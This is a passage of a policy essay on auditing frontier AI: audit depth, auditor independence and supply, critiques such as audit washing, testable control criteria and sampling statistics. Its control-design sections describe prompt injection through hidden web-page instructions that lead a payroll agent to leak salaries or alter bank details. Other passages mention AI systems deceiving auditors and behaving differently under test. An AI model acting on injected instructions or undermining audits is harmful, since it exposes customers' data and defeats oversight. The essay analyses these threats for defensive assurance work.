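A harder problem is that voluntary audits put the companies that accept them at a disadvantage. A developer that agrees to an audit has to pay for it and may have to delay a release, while a less careful rival can make the same claims without one. The proposal is that every frontier developer should take part, with some of the pressure to do so coming from government purchasing and insurance. Illinois has gone further by passing a law that requires audits from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level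 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a person who can inspect a model's weights may be able to leak them. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a "clean team" sees a rival's confidential records but takes no part in commercial decisions. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, use its computers, or divide the material so that nobody sees all of it. The board would get the full report and the public a summary, and the auditor would attest that the summary was fair.

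Technology may eventually reduce the need for such trust. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system that runs evaluations inside protected hardware, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. So far it has worked only with small models that were not in commercial use.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed audits close to the deeper levels. Outside evaluators would work inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material from a report, but not a finding because it was unfavourable.

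The critics Krywko interviewed for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* were unconvinced. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. AAL-2 partly addresses this by including staff interviews. Chiodo also objects to the right to redact, and Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The paper would send disputes over redaction to arbitration, so the company would at least not make the final decision.

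Their other worry, which is harder to answer, is that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff may find it difficult to criticise them. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues suggest embedded auditors too, citing the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. Close contact helps auditors learn what a company does in practice, but it also makes it harder for them to stay detached. Using several independently chosen teams would help, but the paper requires this only at AAL-4.

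### Too few auditors

According to a January 2026 estimate, only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time for the specialised organisations that assess frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. Developers can lure their staff away with high salaries. According to Chiodo, an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

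In Kahn's article, Brundage responds by proposing "dream teams" drawn from accounting firms, penetration testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. Under the paper's plan, a lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit and hire specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. A training and accreditation programme would draw in academics, including graduate students who want extra income. This seems workable for AAL-1, which a small team can carry out, but less so for AAL-3, which would occupy several organisations for years at each developer.

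Strict independence also makes the shortage worse. Many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but letting other team members take part if they disclose theirs. In other professions, concerns about independence begin when a firm earns 10% or 15% of its fees from one client. The paper says AI auditors may need a looser limit because there are so few frontier developers to work for.

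At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. The money could come from insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. The authors wanted progress on this by the end of 2026, but they do not recommend a particular funding arrangement. AAL-3 therefore depends on both new technology and a way of paying for audits that nobody has settled.

### Whether the higher levels are possible yet

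When they published, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. The main obstacle is that an auditor can examine everything the company provides and still not know what it has left out, and an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

One proposed remedy is compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its chips so that little computing goes unexplained. Another is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about private data without revealing the data. A developer might one day use it to prove that a system has a certain property while keeping the weights secret, but these proofs still require too much computing to be practical at scale. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss the technical foundations such evidence would need, according to FAR.AI's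 *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The meeting suggests that interest is serious but the work is still at an early stage.

Some of AAL-3 could begin with older methods, such as embedded auditors, background checks and rewards for whistleblowers. The paper recommends trying these now but warns that intensive vetting of auditors will probably not scale.

The paper expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if people invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets, but in September Krywko reported that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit. AVERI staff helped write a first standard for outside evaluators, AEF-1, which covers issues such as access and conflicts of interest. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard". The paper also acknowledges that frontier AI lacks accepted audit criteria that are detailed enough. The deeper audit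 therefore has the same main weakness as the accountants' approach, however much access the auditor gets.

The AI system, as well as the company, could deceive auditors. In January 2026 the paper estimated that AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to plan in sophisticated ways to undermine an audit, and it expected that auditors would eventually have to guard against this too. Test awareness already makes a model's good behaviour in an audit harder to interpret.

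## The view that standardised AI audits will measure the wrong things

Supporters of ordinary attestation and of deeper audits disagree about how much an auditor must see, but both expect a good enough audit to produce a reliable conclusion. Sceptics, including legal scholars, digital rights organisations and some people who study algorithm audits, doubt this. They fear that auditors will settle on properties that are convenient to certify, and that buyers and the public will take the result as evidence that an AI system does no harm. Few oppose auditing altogether. They make four arguments, not all of which are against standardisation itself.

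### Harm depends on where and how people use a system

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that summarises job applications. One employer's recruiters read the summaries beside the originals, so a summary that omits a qualification does little harm. Another employer automatically rejects everyone whose summary omits it. The tool would get the same accuracy score at both employers, but far more people would miss out on a job at the second because of its mistakes. Neither employer could tell from a certificate for the tool how much harm to expect.

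In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) criticise treating risk as "an objective property of AI models themselves". They argue that risk depends on context and that people choose which risks to name and measure. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) consider it futile to label a complex AI system "trustworthy" before it reaches the market. They think trustworthiness requires continuing checks, communication and accountability, both from the technology and from the institution that uses it. They studied public bodies, whose AI systems citizens often cannot avoid.

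The argument matters especially in the European Union. Its AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, and on the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that Europe had never before used such standards or the CE mark to show compliance with fundamental rights. A kettle that passes a laboratory electrical test will probably be safe in a kitchen, but whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on who applies and what the employer does with its output.

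Security depends on context too. A well-run payroll service can still leak salaries if a customer's managers share a password. Each security report or certificate therefore covers only a stated scope. An AI certificate could likewise cover only a stated use, such as summarising applications for recruiters who also read the originals, and lapse when that use changes.

Standards can also be very specific. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, mentions that European toy safety has separate standards for trampolines and children's chemistry sets, and another that covers board games based on smell. So the argument from context counts against general certificates, but not against standardisation itself.

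Europe has nevertheless leaned towards general standards for AI. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Commission's research service wants a small number of requirements that apply across all sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission had so far asked the responsible committee only for general standards.

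Specific standards are harder to write for general-purpose models, because nobody can list everything that people will do with them. An auditor could still certify some facts that matter in every use, such as how well the developer protects the model's weights. But a buyer would learn very little from a certificate that the model is "fair" or "harmless" in general.

### Technical committees lack the authority to settle contested values

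Supporters of attestation propose testing a hiring tool's fairness by checking whether selection rates for different groups stay within a tolerance. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer counts anyone with five years' unbroken experience as qualified. Fifty of the men and 30 of the women meet that rule, so a tool that applies it perfectly selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To select 40% of each group, the tool would have to reject ten men who meet the rule and accept ten women who do not.

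One person may think the perfectly accurate tool is fair, while another may object that its rule penalises women who took time off to raise children. An auditor can measure selection rates and errors precisely, but those measurements do not show which tool is fair. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu (2022), notes that lawyers and computer scientists define fairness differently, and that fairness can conflict with accuracy, efficiency and privacy. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* suggests that fairness audits appeal to people partly because they seem objective and defensible. That appearance can hide the fact that someone had to choose how to measure fairness.

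The AI Act raises a similar difficulty about risk. The Commission's proposal required any risk that remains in a "high-risk" system, such as one used in hiring, to be "acceptable". Laux and colleagues argue that deciding what is acceptable requires a value judgement, and that the Act leaves that judgement mostly to developers and technical experts, giving little say to ordinary citizens, who may see the risks differently.

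Much of that power goes to committees. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, arguably the most important actors in the 2021 draft, although the text named neither. A company that follows their standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. It may interpret the law itself, but following the standards is cheaper and safer, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected most of the real rule-making to happen in the standards bodies. Even an ordinary safety standard involves deciding how much risk people should bear, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the result.

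The final Act kept this arrangement, and *Standardised bias?* finds that it leaves much of the technical detail on biased data to standards bodies. According to *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, over half the members of the responsible committee represent corporate interests, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. Most experts in a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought civil society groups faced prohibitive barriers to taking part, including the time required and the dominance of industry. As *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* explains, the standards bodies' own guidelines also prohibit them from addressing legal compliance, which makes them an odd choice for questions about rights.

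Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought courts might treat the arrangement as an unlawful transfer of the Commission's power to private bodies. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) replies that the EU's Court of Justice recognises such delegation and that the EU often uses it, but still asks whether delegation gives affected citizens enough protection.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves give the best answer to the objection about values, in a 2024 paper on standards under the AI Act. They propose "ethical disclosure by default", under which standards would specify minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, and leave the hard ethical decisions to people with the legitimacy to make them locally. In the hiring example, the supplier would report selection rates and errors for each group without calling the tool fair. The legislature could set a tolerance,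 or the employer could agree on one with its staff.

Disclosure still requires value judgements, because somebody decides which groups and errors to report, and an employer who reads the figures may not share the applicants' interests. But a committee would have much less to decide, and auditors would check figures rather than a verdict on fairness. The argument therefore counts heavily against standards that declare a system fair or its risks acceptable, but much less against standards for measuring and reporting.

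### Audits drift towards what is easy to document

The accounting scholar Michael Power gave the classic account of this problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the activity itself, and that organisations reshape their work to make it auditable.

An auditor might ask the payroll supplier for evidence that somebody oversees the AI assistant. The supplier might respond by keeping careful minutes of its risk committee's meetings. The next year, the auditor would see better minutes and report progress. Nobody would have lied, but the assistant might still disclose salaries as often as before.

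The risk of liability gives auditors a reason to prefer simple records. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, reported one commenter's view that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor can give a yes-or-no answer on whether a company has a policy on bias, but usually not on whether the policy works. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that legal duties will turn into organisational projects in a field that traditional auditors, standards bodies and investors largely shape.

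A privacy assessment can give a misleading picture of a company's conduct. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment. Goodman and Tréhu cite research by Chris Hoofnagle, who found that success in these assessments had little to do with good privacy practice. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although it had lost several court rulings in the same period, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessors had measured the company against its own goals, as SOC 2 auditors partly do.

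Goodman and Tréhu saw a similar weakness in the Digital Services Act before the European platform audits began. The law required auditors to verify that a platform had assessed its risks and that its remedies fitted its own findings, but not to assess the risks independently.

Testing behaviour directly avoids some of this, but companies can aim at a test as well. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* warns that a system may meet a standard narrowly at the expense of the standard's purpose. In the proposed test, the payroll assistant faces 10,000 published requests for other people's pay. A supplier could train the assistant to refuse those requests and close variants, but leave it vulnerable to other requests for the same information. Suppliers have more incentive to do this as more buyers rely on the test.

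The best reply is that some controls that are easy to document also matter. If a former employee's account stays open, someone can use it to get into the system, so checking that accounts are closed on time addresses a real danger. Paperwork is misleading only where it has little to do with the harm. Testers can also keep some of their test requests secret and replace them regularly, and an auditor with deeper access can interview staff and follow up anything suspicious.

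But these remedies sacrifice some standardisation. Outsiders cannot easily repeat a secret test, and two auditors who follow different suspicions will produce reports that are hard to compare. To make reports comparable, someone must decide in advance what every auditor will record, and that gives companies a target. This argument therefore counts against standardisation itself more than the others do. It gives buyers a reason to expect audit results to look better than the systems behind them, though it does not make standardised audits useless.

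### A favourable report can shield the company

Audit washing means using an inadequate audit to give false assurance that a company complies with norms or laws. When this happens, Goodman and Tréhu write, "the audited entity can claim credit without doing the work". The term comes from greenwashing.

One of their examples is HireVue, which sells AI hiring software. The company advertised its product as having passed a civil rights audit, but critics questioned how independent the auditors were and how much they had examined. People had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the result on HireVue's website.

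Even an independent and critical audit may change little. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned an audit of its record on civil rights in the United States. The auditors' final report in July 2020 described some of the company's decisions to leave up posts by President Trump as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals, and nothing obliged the company to adopt any. This was not mainly an audit of an algorithm, but an AI audit would have the same weakness if nobody could enforce its findings.

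The company's control over the auditor makes audit washing easier. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) finds clear precedents in other fields, where auditors were compromised because their clients chose, paid or employed them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

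Weak independence rules may mislead buyers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluators that AVERI staff helped to write. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could assess a company that was about to hire them. He also thinks the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access after a harsh report. AEF-1 describes its conditions as a minimum, but buyers may assume that an evaluator who meets them is much more independent than the standard requires.

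A report could also protect a company in court. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for independent verification organisations and says companies would opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Under its model, the government sets standards for outcomes and licenses the organisations that check them. If legal clarity meant protection from lawsuits, a shallow check could fail to prevent an injury and then make it harder for the victim to get compensation.

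Much of the evidence on audit washing supports better standards. Goodman and Tréhu say that audit washing is common when companies audit themselves without clear standards, and they want common standards partly to guard against it. A published rule on scope would have made it harder for HireVue to present a narrow audit as a broad one. Goodman and Tréhu also expect well-designed audits to do for technology what financial audits did for business in the twentieth century.

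Defenders of early audits can also argue that an imperfect audit may be better than none, since the usual alternative is the company's own word. This holds if buyers treat the report as one piece of evidence among several, but not if they drop checks they would otherwise have made or if a court excuses the company because it passed. Legal protection for companies that pass should therefore wait until there is good evidence that the audits detect the harms in question.

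### Audits that work only under certain conditions

In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, accepts that outside assessment of AI could be valuable but calls the policy design "devilishly tricky". It warns that a poorly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow in scope to change what employers do.

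A companion piece, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), explains why good assessments are hard to design. Outside assessors may have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and bring wider expertise. But they struggle to build tests that measure what they intend and cannot easily predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

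In *Assessing AI* (2025), Miranda Bogen notes that people use "auditing", "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and "assurance" interchangeably. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), she argues that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. Her team sorted hundreds of methods by breadth and independence, and found that each involved a trade-off between access and credibility. A company's own reviewers can see a great deal but have trouble convincing outsiders, while independent auditors are more credible but see less.

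Bogen recommends clear goals, a mix of methods, specific metrics and funding for independent oversight, each of which would help with a weakness that the sceptics identify. A clear goal makes it harder for a company to advertise a narrow test as a general endorsement. A mix of methods can catch harms that a single metric misses, and outside funding makes assessors less dependent on the companies they assess.

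*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), draws on interviews with experts in fields including cybersecurity, aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. It reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, because it depends on principles, standards and methods of assessment. CDEI thought voluntary certification of AI might be premature while so many standards were unfinished. ISO/IEC 42001, published later that year, filled one gap, but it covers how organisations manage AI rather than how AI systems behave.

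CDEI wanted people to start discussing certification early, so that it would develop alongside the standards and tests it needs. Its findings support sceptics who think certification is not ready yet more than any who think it never will be.

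## Whether AI controls can be defined well enough to test

An AI certificate needs to be based on tests, and an auditor can only run a test if somebody has defined precisely what counts as passing. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to have five qualities. Relevant criteria produce information that helps readers make decisions, and complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. Reliable criteria lead different examiners to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Neutral criteria are free from bias, and understandable criteria produce information that readers can follow. The standard also rules out vague descriptions of expectations.

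Suppose the payroll supplier turns its assistant into an agent that can look up tax rules on the web and email customers. The supplier asks an auditor to test two controls. The leaver control is "The company removes an employee's access within 24 hours of their leaving." The web-page control, which addresses prompt injection through instructions hidden in a page, is "The agent does not disclose customer data when a web page tells it to."

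### Two controls and five tests

| Quality | Leaver control | Web-page control |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Passes. An open account gives a former employee a way in. | Passes. Customers worry about leaks of pay and bank details. |
| Completeness | Mostly passes. Staff records list every leaver, though the company may need to add contractors. | Fails. Attackers can also hide instructions in emails and uploaded files. |
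| Reliability | Passes once the company defines when someone has "left". | Fails. Testers would choose different pages, and an agent may resist a page once and obey it the next time. |
| Neutrality | Passes. The supplier chose the 24 hours, but readers can see the figure. | Unclear. The result depends on who picks the pages. |
| Understandability | Passes. | Fails. Readers would take it to mean "never", which no test can establish. |

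Even the leaver control can be tested only because someone chose a time limit. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* mentions guidance from 2022 on "immediate" restriction of access when remote employees lose their jobs. Two auditors could disagree about whether three hours is immediate. SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, requires each organisation to disable a leaver's access within a period it sets itself, which gives auditors a definite limit to test against.

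The web-page control lacks a number, but its deeper problem is that it describes an outcome across every page anyone might write, whereas the leaver control describes a step the company takes. A comparable security control would be "no former employee ever gets into our systems", which no auditor could confirm either. Security auditors instead test a step that makes such access less likely.

### Rewriting the web-page control

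The supplier could do the same for its agent. A new version might read: "After the agent reads an outside web page, separate software blocks it from sending an email or opening a web address not on an approved list, until a named employee agrees. The software logs each decision." The restriction on addresses matters because an agent can leak a salary just by opening a web address that contains it.

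This is an operating control, and an auditor could test it much like the leaver control. They could inspect the settings, try a few actions the software should block, and sample 25 outgoing emails to check whether an employee approved each one. A second auditor with the same logs should get the same result.

But the auditor would no longer be testing whether the agent obeys hidden instructions. The agent may obey them every time, leaving an employee to notice, and that employee may approve 200 emails a day without reading them. The control also does not cover damage inside the company. For example, a hidden instruction could make the agent change the bank account that somebody's wages are paid into.

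The other option is to keep the claim about behaviour and narrow it. For example, it could say, "Version 4.2 of the agent, with the tools listed in the system description, sends out no planted customer record in 1,000 runs, ten on each of 100 web pages chosen by an outside tester." A planted record is a fake one that the tester can search for afterwards, so it is clear what counts as disclosure. Each page is tested ten times because the agent may behave differently from one run to the next.

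The new wording passes the test of reliability and, if the tester is independent, the test of neutrality. But it is a much weaker claim than the original. If the runs were independent, a test with no leaks would let the auditor say with 95% confidence that the agent leaks data in fewer than about 0.3% of such encounters. An agent that met 10,000 pages of this kind in a year could still leak data about 30 times. The 0.3% figure applies only to version 4.2 and is an average over the tester's pages, whereas an attacker can search for one page that works and use it repeatedly.

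Somebody must also decide how many leaks are acceptable. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggests that financial institutions divide this work. The team that runs an AI system would show what it had tested and what risk remained. A separate function would challenge the test plan and the thresholds, and internal audit would then assess whether the controls were well designed and, where relevant, working. An institution that lacked the independence or expertise to do this would bring in outsiders. This would prevent the team from setting its own thresholds unchallenged, but each institution would still set its own, so thresholds could differ between institutions.

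Precise wording can also give a false sense of safety. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) discusses an October 2023 accident involving a driverless Cruise taxi. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the taxi's path. The taxi stopped, then began to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, while the pedestrian was still underneath. It would have met the criterion "The car pulls over after a collision", which is clear and reliable but incomplete, because it makes no exception for a person under the car.

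### What the catalogues require

Several organisations have published catalogues of AI controls, so auditors do not have to invent their own. Most of the requirements cover how a company manages AI or whether it has a particular safeguard, and few specify how well an AI system must behave.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 reference controls. One requires the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, and to specify criteria for using those measures. Under this management requirement, the payroll supplier would have to write criteria for its agent, but the standard does not specify how strict they must be. The supplier could comply whether it tolerated one leak in 10,000 attempts or one in ten.

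The main clauses of the standard are easier to turn into questions for an auditor. Surve and colleagues broke them down into 159 questions, one for each obligation that an auditor can assess separately. They then applied their method to a fictional company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The company conformed on 89.9% of the questions, but only 34.3% of those conforming results reached the paper's "High-assurance" category. Other reasonable definitions of that category gave figures from 22.4% to 46.2%. The example illustrates how an organisation can meet an obligation through a practice that it barely monitors, but because the company is fictional, it is not evidence of how real certificate holders perform.

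The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is much longer, with 243 controls in its first version. One control, quoted in the Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, requires independent assessments "according to relevant standards at least annually". That too is a management requirement. The next control also requires assessments after significant changes, which suits AI better than a yearly schedule.

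The matrix is more useful for its instructions to auditors. These differ for companies that build models and companies that build applications on them, so the payroll supplier and the developer of its model would face different checks. Under Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, auditors should find out whether technical audits such as red-teaming are formalised. Under Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, they should look for records of red-teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. An auditor can follow both instructions fairly easily, but neither sets a result that the red-teaming must achieve, so a company with thorough records could satisfy them even if those records showed serious failures.

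NIST, the US standards agency, proposed control overlays for AI in August 2025. They adapt controls from its existing catalogue, SP 800-53, to particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents that work together. One of the catalogue's controls, least privilege, limits users to the access that their tasks require. It also covers "processes acting on behalf of users", a description that fits AI agents well. An auditor can test this operating control by comparing a list of the payroll agent's permissions with its tasks, and can then report that the agent is able to read bank details it never needs. An overlay can also specify details that the catalogue leaves to each organisation, which would bring organisations closer to a single criterion.

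AIUC-1 covers behaviour most directly. According to Sigman, it applies to a particular use of an agent, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a whole organisation. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* paraphrases the January 2026 version, which has 49 requirements. Fifteen are about accountability, such as naming a person responsible for each change to a system. Many others require safeguards against a particular failure, such as leaks of personal information. Six require outside specialists to test the agent, five of them at least every three months. One of those five covers tool calls, which are the agent's requests to other software, and includes checking whether the agent takes unauthorised actions or obtains restricted information. This requirement is about behaviour and covers much of what the web-page control was meant to prevent.

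Yet even here, the requirement as paraphrased is that somebody tests the agent, with no maximum number of failures. LatticeFlow's page has a place for concrete pass-or-fail evaluations for each requirement, but it lists none for AIUC-1 so far. Certification does involve thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Whether a system passes therefore depends on the scenarios and the pass mark, and a buyer who reads only the standard's list of requirements would not know how hard the test was. Buyers have another reason to ask about the test because, by Sigman's account, AIUC helps the client fix any gaps before it runs the scenarios.

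Some requirements sound like guarantees of results but are only about effort. *Information security and integrity*, part of the AI audit toolkit from the UK privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes the control "Security measures are in place to prevent privacy attacks on AI models". These attacks include model inversion, in which someone who already knows a little about a person uses the model to work out more. If a company has this control, the auditor may have confirmed only that it has taken some measures against the attack, though a reader might conclude that the company can resist it.

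### Revision of the SOC 2 criteria

The AICPA has issued a draft revision of its general Trust Services Criteria that includes material on AI, but it has not issued criteria specifically for AI. Umesh reports that the draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and risks from automated decisions. If the AICPA approves the revision, it will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, and suppliers may adopt it earlier.

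Points of focus are only prompts. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the test is whether the supplier's controls materially meet the criteria. The payroll supplier's auditor would be prompted to ask about manipulation of the agent, but the prompt alone would not oblige the supplier to have a particular control, let alone one that stops a stated share of attacks.

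Unlike the 2022 update, the draft would also change the criteria themselves, by merging overlapping ones, dropping some and adding requirements where the AICPA sees a need. In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG expects a set of criteria written specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, the shorter version for the general public. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AICPA also proposed changes to the separate criteria for describing a supplier's system. A supplier could use that description to state which model and tools its agent had.

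The revision will probably make questions about AI a routine part of SOC 2 examinations. It is less likely to make the answers comparable, because each supplier will still design its own controls and measure them against its own commitments.

### The European standards are late

The European Union needs testable criteria more urgently, because its AI Act relies on harmonised standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline. By the end of 2025 the two bodies had adopted some international standards, such as one on AI terminology, but had not published any harmonised standards for the Act.

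The first of the drafts went out for public comment in October 2025. It covered quality management systems, so here too a standard for management came before standards for behaviour. That month CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the rest, partly by letting a draft skip its final vote if national members had already approved it at the comment stage. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The delay in the standards was one reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

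The committee was slow partly because it works by consensus among national delegations and many of its experts have other jobs. Its task was also harder than adapting an existing standard. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of people whom a product affects. A standard for the Act therefore has to set requirements for the product that are detailed enough to check. The finished standards will go further than any of the catalogues above if they contain measurable requirements for accuracy and robustness, but they will resemble ISO/IEC 42001 if the committee reaches consensus by leaving the measures to each company.

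### Requiring effort or requiring results

Better drafting cannot solve the problem if nobody knows of a control that works. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read. Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers learned to send commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's text as a command, and an auditor can check that the code does this. A language model receives its instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and has no equally dependable way to keep them apart. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages and adding filters both reduce the number of successful attacks, but some still succeed.

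In its test plan, AMTSO (2026), an association that works on security product testing, compares web firewalls with products that protect AI systems. A web firewall checks traffic against fixed rules and known patterns, while an AI protection product makes a probabilistic judgement about what a piece of text is meant to achieve. An auditor can work out what a firewall rule will block by reading it, but cannot tell from an AI filter's settings which attacks it will miss.

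If a standard requires a result that nobody can reliably achieve, every supplier will fail an honest audit, but if it requires only a sensible effort, a supplier with a poor filter can pass alongside one with a good filter. The catalogues mostly require only effort, even where the stakes are highest. In LatticeFlow's paraphrase, AIUC-1 requires suppliers to implement and document guardrails against catastrophic misuse, including chemical and nuclear threats. An auditor can confirm that the documents exist without learning whether the guardrails would stop a determined person.

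Supporters of ordinary attestation can reply that security controls are not guarantees either. A company may close every leaver's account within 24 hours and still lose its customer list to an employee who copied it on their last afternoon. Some security controls also work only some of the time. Virus scanners miss new viruses, and people trained to spot fraudulent emails still click on them. Auditors accept these controls and buyers still find the reports useful, so it would be unreasonable to reject AI assurance because it cannot offer certainty either.

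The reply is right about guarantees, but an auditor learns less from confirming that a filter ran than from confirming that an account was closed. Nobody can log in through a closed account, so the auditor knows that one route into the system is shut. A filter may run on every web page and still let an attack through. Virus scanners have the same limitation, but a company with good security also has many controls that do close a route. An agent with broad permissions has fewer of these controls and depends more on the model and its filters.

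Suppliers can change this by limiting what an agent can do. If the payroll agent that reads the web has no access to salaries, no web page can make it disclose them, and an auditor can test that restriction as easily as the leaver control. For controls of this kind, AI assurance can be about as precise as security assurance. However, the restriction makes the agent less useful, since customers may want one that can look up a tax rule and apply it to somebody's pay.

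Restricting an agent's access does not prevent harm that lies in the answer itself, such as wrong tax advice to an employee or a biased summary of their work. The supplier has no permission it can revoke without removing the feature. An auditor can report how often the agent made mistakes in a particular test, but somebody still has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

Accountants can already report such figures without deciding whether they are good enough. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* describes a service based on "agreed-upon procedures", in which the accountant runs tests the client has agreed to and reports the findings without giving an opinion. The accountant might report that the payroll agent answered 12 of 1,000 tax questions wrongly. The buyer would have to judge whether that was good enough, and a rival supplier might have agreed to an easier set of questions.

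## What evidence an AI auditor would need

An accountant can report that an AI payroll agent answered 12 of 1,000 tax questions wrongly, but a buyer wants to know how it will do on the next million. Forecasting that from the test results takes some arithmetic and several assumptions. Although AI auditors can easily run thousands of tests, their assumptions often fail, while security auditors work with small samples but can mostly rely on theirs.

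### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose the agent leaks data in a fraction p of its encounters with hostile web pages, and a tester runs n independent trials without seeing a leak. Each trial has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. If some value of p would make that probability less than 5%, the auditor can rule it out with 95% confidence. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore the value of p that solves:

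(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is close to 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is roughly −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is roughly −3.

| Clean trials | Failure rates the auditor can rule out | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Above 11% | 113,000 |
| 100 | Above 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | Above 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero.

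A security auditor who finds that all 25 leavers' accounts were closed on time can thus rule out only failure rates above about 11%. If one account stayed open too long, the bound rises to about 18%. Buyers reasonably accept such weak evidence, partly because the company may have had only 60 leavers all year, so an auditor with doubts can check every one. A late closure also does no harm unless the former employee tries to get in, and other controls may stop them if they do.

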